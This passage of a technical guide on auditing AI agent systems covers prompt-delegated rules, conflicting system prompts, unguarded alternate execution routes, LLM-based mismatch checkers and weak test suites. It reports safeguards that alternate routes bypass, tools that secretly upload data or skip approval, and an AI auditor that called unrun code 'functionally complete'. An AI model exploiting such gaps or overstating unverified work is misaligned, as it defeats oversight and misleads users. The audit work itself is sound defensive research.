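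### When the implementation is a prompt

A prompt-delegated claim traces to an English instruction, which the model follows only with some probability, as *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues. The paper describes skills with more than twenty rules, where a model follows some but by the fifth step no longer follows others. It recommends putting any rule that must hold into code and leaving the model only the decisions that need judgement.

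One entry in CodeScribe's configuration file lists the two shell programs that the author agent may run in addition to CodeScribe's own tools. This rule is code-enforced, because the harness checks each tool call before running it. A few lines further down, the file includes a message to the model that the log is the only file in the task's folder it may modify. This rule is prompt-delegated unless file permissions or other code enforce it. An auditor would have to look for those, since one of the two permitted programs is the Python interpreter, which can write to files.

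Compliance also depends on what the rule requires. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares two deployed versions of a conversational agent that ran GPT-4o, now an old model, on the same activities with different prompts. Rules about countable things, such as reply length, changed the agent's behaviour. A rule about challenging the participant had no effect, although the human coders agreed poorly on what counted as a challenge. The agent did not always follow rules that were easy to check.

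A system can legitimately leave some documented behaviour to a prompt. Only a model or a person can judge whether a source supports a sentence, so a critic's check of citations has to rely on a prompt. A prohibition needs more than that, so if "never send files to third parties" exists only as an instruction, the auditor records that nothing enforces it.

A prompt instruction can also be present in the source but never reach the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, whose harness assembles the system prompt at run time and leaves out sections that don't apply, such as version control rules when the folder isn't a repository. The auditor should therefore capture the prompt that the harness actually sends and trace claims to that text.

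The model can also receive instructions that contradict each other. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, examined the system prompts of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. He divided the 1,490-line prompt of one Claude Code version into 56 blocks and found 21 places where blocks interfered with each other. Four were direct contradictions. For example, the general instructions said to "ALWAYS use" a task-list tool called TodoWrite, while the instructions for commits and pull requests said "NEVER use TodoWrite". Another 13 were rules repeated in slightly different words, so a later edit to one copy could create a new conflict. Mason judged that a program could have detected 20 of the 21 without a language model.

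A person would probably read the ban on TodoWrite as an exception to the general rule, and a model may too. Mason analysed only the text, so he can't say how often the contradictions changed what the agent did. He was also the only person to label them.

Language models given vague instructions for reading the three prompts produced another 152 findings, at a total cost of about 27 cents. In October 2026 Mason corrected the paper to say that nobody had recorded a verdict on each finding, so their precision is unknown and they are leads to follow up.

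One of those leads resembles the invented system's memory fault. Gemini CLI had a tool that saved a user's preferences. When a conversation grew too long, another prompt told the model to compress it into a fixed form, which became the model's only memory of the conversation. The form had no field for saved preferences, and Mason concludes that compression was certain to delete them. The model might still copy a preference into another field, so confirming the loss would require running the system. Tracing the claim only as far as the saving tool would have missed the problem, because the tool itself worked.

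Mason assembled the Gemini prompt with every optional section switched on, a combination that users may never see. For Claude Code, he captured 49 sessions and found that only environment details, such as the date and folder, varied within a version. One captured prompt per version may be enough for Claude Code, but an auditor of another system should compare a few sessions before relying on a single prompt.

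### The same action by another route

A single trace link can show that a component exists, but a claim that the agent never does something needs a link for every route to that action. For example, if the harness asks for approval before it runs a shell command, but a plugin can run the same command without asking, the claim "the agent never runs commands without approval" is false even though the harness has approval code.

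Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for such gaps in 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. They recorded each repository's execution surfaces (the routes by which an agent can act), safeguards, testing artefacts and risk scenarios (chains that could lead from a model's decision to a sensitive action). In 152 projects, agents had overlapping routes to similar powers. Gemini CLI, for example, offers command-line, shell, file, browser, web and plugin routes. In 123 projects, the reviewers identified a risk that an action checked in interactive use could run without the same check through another mode, such as an automatic mode or a programming interface.

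Dai and colleagues conclude that safeguards often cover one route and leave equivalent ones open. Their counts support this only indirectly, because they show how many projects have overlapping routes and how many have each type of safeguard somewhere, but not how many routes lack a safeguard. The clearest figures are for safeguards that are missing altogether. For example, 46 of the 153 projects whose agents can reach files outside the intended workspace had no sandbox or other isolation.

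They advise defining a control by what it protects, so that the same rule applies to a file or a password whichever route the agent takes. An auditor can organise the search the same way. Row 10 protects the content of the user's files, and the possible routes out include prompts to a hosted model, web searches, error reports and plugins. The auditor gives each route its own trace link. Row 10 is code-enforced only if code closes every route, and in the invented system the web search route is still open.

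Dai and colleagues warn that their labels record whether a safeguard is present, not whether it works. A project gets the label "sandboxing" if its repository contains a sandbox mechanism. They also didn't calculate agreement between reviewers, and they treat the risk scenarios as candidates for review rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. The same caution applies to the auditor's own table. "Sandbox: present" is a fair entry for a claim that a sandbox exists, but checking a claim that the agent can't leave its workspace requires reading the sandbox's rules and trying to get out.

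## Finding contradictions between descriptions and code

A trace link points the auditor to the relevant code, but someone still has to decide whether that code behaves as documented. A large agent system may have hundreds of tools and thousands of documented functions, too many for one person to read closely, so researchers have built checkers that use a language model to do most of the comparison. How much an auditor can trust a reported contradiction depends on the checker and on how rare real contradictions are.

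### Seven ways a tool can differ from its description

Shi and colleagues split the two conditions in their formula into subtypes. Mismatched functionality (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) has four and undisclosed effects (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim) have three. They illustrate all seven with a tool that handles files:

| Subtype | Condition | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
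| Overclaimed functionality | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | Φ_claim ∩ Φ_act = ∅ | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | No unique Φ_claim | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Resource overconsumption | An undisclosed effect costs more than a threshold τ | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
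| State mutation | An undisclosed effect changes stored state | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder's permissions to every user |
| Data leakage | An undisclosed effect sends sensitive data outside | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the query to a server |

Some tools are inconsistent under the formula but fit none of the four functional subtypes. For example, if a tool's description mentions local and cloud files but its code searches local files and email, Φ_claim and Φ_act overlap and neither contains the other. The simplest solution is to record two findings, an overclaim about cloud files and an undeclared search of email.

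Undeclared effects are harder to spot than overclaims because the task still succeeds, whereas users tend to notice an overclaim eventually when a task fails. In the invented report system, suppose the search tool's description is just "Search the web", but its code builds the queries from the user's files. The tool would leak the user's data, and the finished reports would still look normal.

### How DCIChecker works

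Shi and colleagues' checker, DCIChecker, has two stages and never runs the tool. In the first stage, an ordinary program finds each tool's description and assembles a "code bundle". The bundle contains the function that the server calls when a model requests the tool, and the project's own functions called from there, down to three levels. It also lists sensitive calls, such as network requests and file deletions, with their arguments where the program can work them out. Three levels cover most tools, since only 4.7% of the remaining calls at that depth led to more of the project's own code. A developer could still hide an upload on the fourth level.

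In the second stage, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded) compares the description with the bundle twice, once with a direct prompt to determine whether they are consistent and once with a reverse prompt to determine whether they are inconsistent. Each time, the model returns a label and its reasons. DCIChecker accepts the result if the labels agree, including on the subtype. Otherwise, it gives the model both sets of reasons in a third prompt, with instructions to read the code and description for itself first, then separate real violations from trivial ones.

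The direct and reverse questions are logically equivalent, so a reliable judge would answer both the same way. On 400 real tools, the model's two labels differed 38% of the time.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse prompt only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what the user seems to expect. When asked to confirm a match, the model accepted all but the obvious mismatches, and when asked to find fault, it reported too many. The wording of their prompts also encourages both errors, since the direct prompt describes the model's goal as finding faithful implementations and the reverse prompt describes it as detecting deviations.

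The direction of this bias can vary. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to gpt-4.1-mini about 142 Java methods, half of them with wrong documentation. Asking whether code and documentation were consistent produced more alarms than asking whether there was an inconsistency. The first question led the model to report style problems and missing error handling, while the second made it look for a specific wrong word or line. On a larger set in which 90% of the documentation was right, the first question produced fewer false alarms than the second. An auditor therefore can't assume the bias has a particular direction and correct for it. It is safer to ask both questions and read the code wherever the answers differ.

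DCIChecker's recall of 97.5% overstates the recall to expect in a real audit, because it was measured on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged tools. In the full data, unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by eight to one. The researchers found 8 false alarms among the 200 flagged tools they checked and 5 missed mismatches among the 200 unflagged ones. If the same error rates hold in the full data, DCIChecker found about 1,830 real mismatches and missed about 380, a recall of roughly 83%. That estimate rests on only five missed cases, so the true figure could easily be 70% or 90%. The precision of 96% needs no such correction, because the 200 flagged tools were a random sample of all those DCIChecker flagged.

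Security scanners are a poor substitute for DCIChecker because they look for unsafe code, and safe code can still behave differently from its description. Of the 197 confirmed mismatches among the 400 tools, DCIChecker found 192, while two widely used scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, flagged 34 and 5 respectively.

### How common the mismatches are

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools in the study (9.93%). Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description, it flagged 11.2%. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool. All the servers were written in Python, so the rates may differ in other languages.

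Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of the cases. According to one tool's description, the user had to approve each order to a currency exchange, but the code submitted orders without approval. Another tool, for converting a "local PDF file", uploaded the file to an outside service. Undeclared effects made up about a quarter of all cases.

About 8% of the servers (183) contained 60% of the mismatches. In servers with several, two-thirds of the affected tools had that server's most common subtype of mismatch. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat their own habits and templates. An auditor who finds a tool whose description includes an approval step missing from its code should therefore check the same developer's other tools for the same fault.

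Other studies also find many errors, but their rates aren't comparable because they count different things. *From Docs to Descriptions* reports wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 of 10,831 servers, while Fan and colleagues confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills. A skill usually contains more text than a tool description, so it has more statements that can be wrong.

### Deciding which differences to report

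Code nearly always contains details its documentation leaves out, and a model that treats each omission as an inconsistency will flag almost everything. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular projects. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 flagged at least 90% of them as inconsistent and GPT-4.1 at least 82%. The researchers wanted to flag only over-promises, where the code lacks something in the documentation, and direct mismatches, where the two conflict. They wanted to exclude under-promises, where the code does something the documentation doesn't mention.

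Telling the model not to report under-promises hardly helped. It still flagged 98% of the functions in a test of 52. DocPrism instead makes the model fill in a form with a yes-or-no question for each category, and a separate program deletes the answers about under-promises. This reduced the share of flagged functions to 14% and raised precision from 0.12 to 0.71. On all 1,991 functions, DocPrism flagged 17%, and 63% of the flagged functions had a real error. So at least 11% of the functions had wrong documentation or code. The true share is unknown because nobody checked the unflagged functions.

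DocPrism's filter suits an auditor looking for overclaims, but it would remove the most important evidence about a prohibition. For example, it would discard an undisclosed upload as an under-promise. For row 10 of the claim list, which concerns sending files to third parties, the auditor needs a checker that reports undeclared effects.

About a third of DocPrism's false findings arose because the model was given only one function and none of the code it calls. For example, one function was documented as printing "bug information", which it got by calling info(). The model couldn't tell what info() returned, so it reported a mismatch. DCIChecker's code bundle addresses this problem.

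Xu and colleagues also tested C4RLLaMA, a model that other researchers had trained for the same task. It had a precision of 0.83 on a standard dataset that pairs old comments with newer code. But when tested on 500 Java functions with their actual documentation, it flagged all of them, and only about 8% of its findings in a sample were right. A checker's published accuracy may be a poor guide to how it will do on the system under audit, so it is worth checking about 50 of its verdicts by hand first, including some for descriptions that it passed.

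*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to list the capabilities declared in a skill's documentation and another to list those in its code. Because the agent that reads the code has a separate task, the documentation is less likely to bias what it finds. Each capability is a pair of a resource and a level of access, such as "files, write". Comparing the two lists shows a match, too much declared, too little declared, or a mixture of the last two. The mixture covers the kind of tool that falls between Shi and colleagues' subtypes.

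SkillProbe's verdicts depend heavily on which model it uses. On the same 20 skills, GPT-5.2-Codex labelled 5% "conditional", meaning that a person should review them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 45% that way. The skills have no human labels, so we can't tell which model was more accurate. Guo and colleagues also write that over 90% of 2,500 popular skills failed the audit, but in their own results about 70% passed, most of them with minor findings.

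Unlike the other checkers, SkillProbe also looks for dangerous combinations of skills. For example, one skill might return unfiltered text from the web and another might run whatever text it receives as a command. Guo and colleagues linked any two skills that shared one of nine types of risk, whether or not anyone would use the two together. Their report that the 499 skills with such risks form one connected network is therefore less alarming than it sounds.

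### Running tests written from the documentation

CASCADE, built by Kiecker and colleagues, runs the code, whereas all these other checkers only read it. Their main example, from a widely used Java library, is startsWithAny, a method that checks whether a text starts with any of several prefixes. Its documentation described the comparison as case-insensitive, so "HELLO World!" should match the prefix "hell", but the code was case-sensitive. The developers later corrected that word in the documentation. The mismatch is hard to see in the code because the comparison happens several calls deeper. When the researchers asked gpt-4.1-mini directly, it usually found no inconsistency.

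CASCADE first has the model turn the documentation into a list of statements of the form "if this condition holds, then this happens", and write a test for each. It then runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, CASCADE reports nothing. If one fails, the code may be at fault, but the model may also have written a bad test. To tell these apart, CASCADE deletes the body of the method, has the model write a new one from the documentation alone, and runs the same tests on that. Each test then has one of four outcomes:

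| Existing code | Regenerated code | Example for startsWithAny | What CASCADE concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | "hello" should match "he" | No sign of a mismatch |
| Fail | Fail | "hello world" should not match "hello" or "world", because the model assumed that every prefix has to match | The test is probably wrong |
| Fail | Pass | "HELLO World!" should match "hell" | Evidence of a mismatch |
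| Pass | Fail | "Hello" should not match "a", but the new code always returns true | The new code is probably wrong |

CASCADE reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the existing code and passes on the regenerated code, and no test does the reverse. The second condition can hide real errors. In Kiecker and colleagues' example of a bad test, the text is "Hello world!" with a capital H, the prefixes are "h", "he" and "world", and the test expects no match. This test would pass on the existing code, which is case-sensitive, and fail on correctly regenerated code, although the paper says it would fail on the existing code. That one bad test would make CASCADE discard its correct finding about startsWithAny.

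The researchers evaluated CASCADE on 71 methods whose developers had later corrected the documentation, and on the corrected versions. Running the tests on the existing code alone found 41 of the errors and raised 27 false alarms. Adding the regenerated code and the second condition reduced the false alarms to 2, but also reduced the errors found to 15.

The method works best on ordinary functions with predictable results, which make up much of a harness. It works poorly for claims about behaviour that is left to a prompt, because a test may pass on one run and fail on the next. It tests only what the documentation mentions, so it will usually miss an undocumented upload.

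### How many alarms are real

With 15 correct alarms and 2 false ones, the checker had a precision of 0.88, but half the documentation in that test was wrong. In most systems, a much smaller share is wrong. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 pairs of code and documentation, of which 100 are inconsistent. The number of true alarms is 100 times the recall. Specificity is the share of consistent pairs that the checker does not flag, so the number of false alarms is 900 times one minus the specificity.

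Kiecker and colleagues measured recall and specificity on a set with this proportion of errors. CASCADE had a recall of 0.21 and a specificity of 0.96. Asking gpt-4.1-mini whether the code and documentation were consistent gave a recall of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.58.

| For 1,000 pairs, 100 of them inconsistent | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
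| CASCADE | 21 | 36 | 79 | 37% |
| Direct question | 67 | 378 | 33 | 15% |

The paper reports precisions of 0.39 and 0.15 for this case. Rounding explains most of the small difference for CASCADE. Its precision fell from 0.88 to 0.39 even though the checker hadn't changed. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs were inconsistent, CASCADE would give about 2 true alarms and 40 false ones.

Xu and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes to check each function that DocPrism flagged. At ten minutes each, CASCADE's 57 alarms would take a little over one working day to check, and the 445 from the direct question would take nearly two working weeks. Checking the larger set finds three times as many errors, which may be worth the extra time for the claims at the top of the list.

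An auditor learns very little when CASCADE reports no inconsistency. Before the check, a pair has a 10% chance of being inconsistent. Of the 943 pairs that CASCADE doesn't flag, 79 are inconsistent, so the chance falls only to about 8%.

These results come from gpt-4.1-mini, an old, small model, and a current one would probably do better. DCIChecker, with a stronger model, had a recall of about 83% and a specificity of about 99.5% after adjustment for its uneven sample. In the same 1,000 pairs, that would mean 83 true alarms and about 5 false ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because tool descriptions are short and many of their faults are obvious, whereas the developers of a mature library had missed every error in the CASCADE test.

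Results from current versions of real projects were similar to the calculated ones. In the nine projects for which Kiecker and colleagues list results, CASCADE gave 30 true alarms and 44 false ones, running mostly on the even older gpt-4o-mini. The researchers reported 13 of the errors to the developers, who have fixed 10. Sometimes the documentation was right and the code was wrong, so a mismatch alone doesn't show which of the two needs fixing. For example, a C# method that should return a random number between any two limits crashed when the lower limit was very high.

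### Checking a whole repository against its paper

Developers often describe research agents in a paper, so the checker has to find the relevant code as well as judge it. Models have done worse at this. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, mostly from bug reports and attempts to reproduce results. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of them. Details omitted from the paper and long inputs were especially hard. *Dude* (2026) describes a system that searches from the paper to the code and from the code to the paper, much as an auditor does with trace links.

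In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited repositories by reading the code and running it. The repositories came from AutoSOTA, a system of agents that does machine learning research and writes reports on it. They had to leave out 92 of the 188 repositories, mostly because a dataset or trained model was missing.

The ReAgent checker begins with a static stage, which runs no code. It turns each claim in the report into a record of the method, dataset, settings and result, finds the corresponding code, and notes anything missing or different. It also writes down what to run and what result to expect. In the dynamic stage, one agent plans the runs and another carries them out. The second agent may fix problems such as broken file paths but may not change the method. ReAgent then labels each claim as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

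The researchers' manual audit found a static problem in 28 of the 96 remaining repositories. In ten, the code differed substantially from the method in the report, and in seven, test data or answers had leaked into training or tuning. ReAgent's static stage caught 23 of the 28 and raised 16 false alarms. Its dynamic stage was right for about 91% of the repositories. Both stages were right for 68 of the 96, compared with 34 for OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, running the same model.

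The static and dynamic results often disagreed. In 33 repositories, rerunning the experiments gave the reported numbers, but in eight of those the code didn't match the report. Rerunning the experiments alone would have missed all eight mismatches, but ReAgent's static stage detected seven of them.

Other audits could usefully adopt the label "blocked" for checks that can't be run in full. One report gave an image quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The full procedure couldn't run because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, probably saved by mistake. Calling this a mismatch would have attributed the lower score to the method instead of the broken download.

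Many audits don't run any code. Agents4Science, a conference for research done largely by AI, published audit reports on the code that came with its submissions. Its *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197 covers a multi-agent system in which agents build and share tools, following rules modelled on flocking birds. The auditor was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which came out in 2025, so the year on the report must be wrong.

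The report matches claims from the paper to specific lines of code. For example, the paper describes an evolutionary step that removes the weakest 20% of agents, and the report cites the five lines that do this. Claude Code found that the folder of "raw experiment data" held only saved web pages listing file names, so it correctly marked the paper's numerical results as impossible to verify.

Some of its other verdicts are too generous. It recorded a "perfect match" for the formula that scores a tool's complexity, although the code it quoted multiplies the total by a "quality gate" that the quoted formula lacks. It gave the paper's value for one threshold as 0.3 in one table and 0.45 in another, and marked both as matching the code.

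Claude Code did not run any of the system, because that required paid access to a model and it had no credentials. It still described the code as "functionally complete" in the summary at the top of its report and wrote "appears functional" in a later heading. Only in the last lines did it state plainly that it had run no execution tests. Anyone who receives such a report should look for that statement first and treat any earlier claim that the code is functional as a judgement based on reading the code.

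## What the tests in the repository show

A passing test supports a claim in the README only if the test would fail when the claim is false. The surest way to check this is to deliberately break the behaviour the claim describes and run the test again.

### From a test to a claim

The auditor should work from the claim list to the tests, because most tests in a large repository concern details that no document mentions. For each row, the auditor takes the lines in the trace link and finds the tests that run them. A coverage tool can list these tests more reliably than a search by name, since a test called test_learning may only check that a folder exists. If there is no test for a row, the auditor enters "no test". The remaining tests are worth skimming for undeclared behaviour. For example, a test named test_upload_usage_report would be a good reason to recheck row 10, the claim that the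 system never sends files to third parties.

Next, the auditor runs the suite on the recorded version and notes how many tests passed, failed and didn't run. Developers often write tests to skip when there is no access key for a paid model, so a run can finish with no failures even though it skipped every test that calls a model.

The auditor also records whether each linked test calls a real model. The documentation for LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, distinguishes unit tests, which use in-memory fakes, from integration tests, which make real network calls. Not every project uses the terms this way, and a test labelled "integration" may still use a fake model. In most cases the auditor can check by running the suite with the network disconnected, because a test that still passes doesn't need a hosted model.

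The next part of a test is the assertion, the line that compares the actual result with the expected one. If a test of row 4 (the system writes reports) asserts only that the output isn't empty, it would pass even if the system returned an apology instead of a report.

Last, the auditor breaks the component in a copy of the code, runs the linked tests and restores the code before trying the next fault. A small change, such as making a function return a wrong answer, is more informative than deleting the whole critic module, which may make dozens of tests fail simply because they can't load the file. If no test fails after a change like this, the suite gives no support to that row.

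### A critic that always answers "reject"

Suppose the invented report system has this test for row 6 (an agent checks each report before delivery):

```python
def test_pipeline_stops_when_critic_rejects():
    writer = FakeModel(answer="Draft report")
    critic = FakeModel(answer="reject")
    pipeline = Pipeline(writer=writer, critic=critic, review=True)
    result = pipeline.run("Summarise the market for bicycles")
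    assert result.status == "stopped"
```

Both FakeModel objects are mocks. A pass shows that the harness calls the critic, recognises the word "reject" and stops the report. It doesn't show whether a real critic would reject bad reports, because the mock would answer "reject" even to a flawless one. The test also switches on the "review" setting, which is off by default, so it passes even though users on the default settings have no critic.

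Five deliberate changes show how little the test protects:

| Change to the system | Does the test fail? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The harness ignores the critic's answer and delivers the report | Yes | The status is no longer "stopped" |
| The harness stops every report, whatever the critic answers | No | The test never tries an approval |
| The harness sends the critic a blank page instead of the draft | No | The mock answers "reject" to anything |
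| Someone deletes the critic's prompt | No | The mock doesn't use the prompt |
| The harness recognises only the exact word "reject" | No | The mock returns exactly that word, but a real model might write "Rejected: two citations are false" |

The developers could catch the second fault by adding a test in which the critic approves, and the third by also checking what text the critic received. Having the mock return replies recorded from a real model would help with the fifth. To find out whether the prompt makes the critic reject bad reports, they would need to run a real model repeatedly on reports with known faults.

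Developers can have good reasons to use mocks. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at BMW and Amazon Web Services use them. A mocked model gives the same answer every time, replies instantly and costs nothing per call, so developers can run the tests after every change. Mocks also let them test rare situations without staging them. To test an agent that diagnoses cloud failures, they fake the tools' output instead of setting up accounts with real faults, then check whether the agent finds the cause they wrote into that output.

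Mocks are also used in testing a real model. In one test of a driver assistance agent, a mock supplies the opening turns, in which the agent greets the customer and reports that the car is fine. The customer then asks for winter tyres, and a real model takes over. The test checks that the real model looks up the available appointments and books one. This gives an auditor evidence of the model's behaviour, but only in one conversation.

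Kohl and colleagues warn that a test in which every component is a mock gives no real insight into how the components work together. They also point out that tests of the code's structure can't detect a missing feature. In one of their examples, they mock the model to test whether the agent calls the right tool with the right parameters. But if the mock supplies the tool's name and parameters, the test confirms only that the harness passed them on.

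### Coverage and mutation score

Nobody can break every component by hand, so developers use three measures of how thorough a test suite is. The first, line coverage, is the share of executable lines that run during the tests. The second, branch coverage, is the share of possible outcomes of the code's decisions that occur during the tests. Suppose the code marks a report "blocked" if the critic rejects it, and then saves the report either way. A single test in which the critic rejects the report runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because no test covers the case where the critic doesn't reject the report.

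Both measures count code that runs, whether or not the test checks the result. A test without any assertion can reach 100% on both. The mutation score is more demanding. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, such as a reversed condition, and runs the tests on every copy:

mutation score = faulty copies on which at least one test fails ÷ all faulty copies.

A score of 100% is seldom possible, because some of the changes make no difference to what the program does.

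Xiong and colleagues applied these measures to the part of the harness that deals with the model's output. For an agent system A, let H(A) be the statements in its harness and S the statements that call a language model. Write s → h if statement h depends on the result of s, directly or through other statements. The LLM-dependent harness code is then

LDH(A) = { h ∈ H(A) : s → h for some s ∈ S }.

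In the critic example, the line that compares the verdict with "reject" belongs to this set, and a line that loads the settings file doesn't. Bugs here matter because this code turns whatever the model writes into actions. The researchers ran the developers' own tests on all ten systems in their study. The percentages below are for LLM-dependent code only:

| System | Tests | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
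|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent | 75 | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT Researcher | 47 | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| PR-Agent | 478 | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| SWE-agent | 90 | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 869 | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| Aider | 489 | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| OpenHands | 2,646 | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| OpenClaw | 2,352 | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Roo Code | 549 | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| Kimi Code | 595 | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Average | | 44% | 41% | 34% |

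On average, the tests would miss two out of three faults. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, and that a coverage report would have counted as tested, but every test passed.

The spread of mutation scores matters more to an auditor than the average. The tests for GPT Researcher, which searches for sources and writes reports much like the invented system, fail to detect more than 95% of the faults. For Kimi Code, a coding agent, the figure is 29%. The number of tests is a poor guide to how many faults they detect. Aider and PR-Agent each have about 20,000 lines of code and just under 500 tests, but Aider's mutation score is twice PR-Agent's.

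All ten systems use mocks heavily, so mocks alone don't explain the low scores. Xiong and colleagues compared the tests of Kimi Code and OpenClaw and attribute much of the difference to how the developers build their mocks. Kimi Code has reusable helpers that produce model replies with all the required fields, replay realistic sequences of calls and imitate the model provider's server. OpenClaw's developers build their mocks mostly from scratch for each test, which makes it hard to test code that runs several steps after the model's reply. This explanation comes from inspecting two systems, but the auditor can still use it for a quick check. If the test folder contains a well-developed fake model, the suite probably tests code deeper in the harness.

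Tests support some kinds of claim less than others. The researchers sampled 700 decision points in the LLM-dependent code and found that the tests never reached half of them. The tests fully covered 38% of decisions about tool calls, the highest share among the main types of work. For decisions about coordinating agents, such as which one acts next, they fully covered only 14% and never reached 63%. They fully covered 18% of decisions about error recovery. A README is quite likely to claim that agents work together and recover from failures, and an auditor can expect to find few useful tests of those claims.

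Code coverage leaves out prompts stored in text files, because they have no lines or branches to execute. Kimi Code's 93% coverage therefore gives no information about the instructions it sends to its model.

### Bugs that the existing tests missed

Low scores would matter less if the untested code were mostly correct. To check whether it is, Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for LLM-dependent code that the existing tests don't reach. It prompts the model to follow the data formats used between the harness's components and lets it look up their definitions. In two hours per project, HarnessTester raised line coverage of this code by an average of 26 percentage points. Without the help on data formats, the gain was about half as large.

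They then ran it on up-to-date releases, limiting it to 100 functions in each codebase, and checked every failing test by hand. They found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Eleven of the new bugs were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77. Writing the tests cost about $82 in total, so an auditor could afford to do the same for the most important rows.

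One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, which controls a web browser. When it saves a session's history, it is supposed to replace passwords and other sensitive values with placeholders. The code did this for plain text and most structured data but skipped lists inside other lists. If the agent had entered an access key in a table, the key stayed readable in the saved file. An auditor checking a claim such as "saved histories never contain your passwords" would have found redaction code, and a test with a password in an ordinary field would have passed. The developers have since fixed the bug.

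If HarnessTester finds no bugs, that is only weak evidence that there are none. It found 43 of 250 old bugs that the existing tests couldn't expose, even though it was told which functions to examine. The better general test generator for each language was tried on the same bugs, and together these generators found two. HarnessTester used GPT-5-mini, a small model, and a stronger one would probably find more. Seven of its other tests were false alarms, in some cases because the test left out data that the real system always supplies.

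### What developers test and what they leave out

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what agent developers test. It uses about 127,000 test functions from 39 frameworks and 439 applications built on them. It classifies a sample of 377 tests from the frameworks and 382 from the applications by the part of the system each one tests. More than 70% of the tests covered tools and workflows, which are mostly ordinary code. Less than 5% covered planning, which depends on the model, and about 1% covered prompts.

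Methods designed for variable output were just as rare. DeepEval, a package that uses a second language model to judge an answer against written criteria, appeared in 1.1% of the sampled tests from applications and in none from frameworks. Mocks and similar stand-ins appeared in 20.5% of the application tests and 23.9% of the framework tests.

In samples of this size, 1% is about four tests, so the figure for prompts could easily be half or double that. Most of the application sample also reflects the habits of ten teams, because ten repositories contain about 70% of all the applications' test functions and the researchers sampled each repository in proportion to its number of tests. The study counted only functions and files with standard test names. Some developers may check their prompts in separate evaluation scripts, which an auditor should look for before writing "no test".

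The study also leaves out 705 of the 1,144 applications that passed its other filters, because they had fewer than two files with a standard test name. An auditor of a small agent system may well find no tests to link.

It is understandable that prompts are tested less than tools. A prompt can produce many acceptable answers, while a tool that converts currencies has one right answer, and testing prompts takes time and money. But without prompt tests, developers can miss later changes in an agent's behaviour. Hasan and colleagues describe an imaginary home assistant that turns on the lights when someone says it is too dark to read. After the provider updates the model without notice, the assistant sometimes asks whether it should turn on a lamp instead of turning on the lights. Tests of the code still pass because the code hasn't changed. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Donheiser, 2026)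 gives a similar example, in which an updated agent passes every unit test but searches the web each time a user types "Hello".

Tests for failures specific to agents are also scarce. Dai and colleagues found few tests of boundary cases, hostile inputs or failures over several tool calls in the 157 projects they studied. Such tests would try to make an agent break a prohibition.

### Tests written by coding agents

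Coding agents write a growing share of tests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner found in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* that the share of agents' proposed code changes that include tests rose from 31% to 52% over the period they studied. They didn't assess the quality of the tests.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) covers more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' and 26% of the others added mocks. Hora and Robbes suggest that agents may rely on mocks because tests that use them are easier to generate automatically. A mock gives assurance only if it behaves like the real component, and it can stop doing so when developers change the component and forget to update the mock.

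These counts don't show that the extra mocks were unnecessary, despite the paper's title. Agents may get more of the tasks where a mock makes sense, such as testing code that calls an outside service. Some of the "other" commits may also contain unlabelled agent work.

In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mocks themselves are right. They removed the mocks from 165 sets of working tests and asked six language models and three coding agents to write them again. The models and agents had to choose which components to replace, decide what each mock should return, and check how the code used it.

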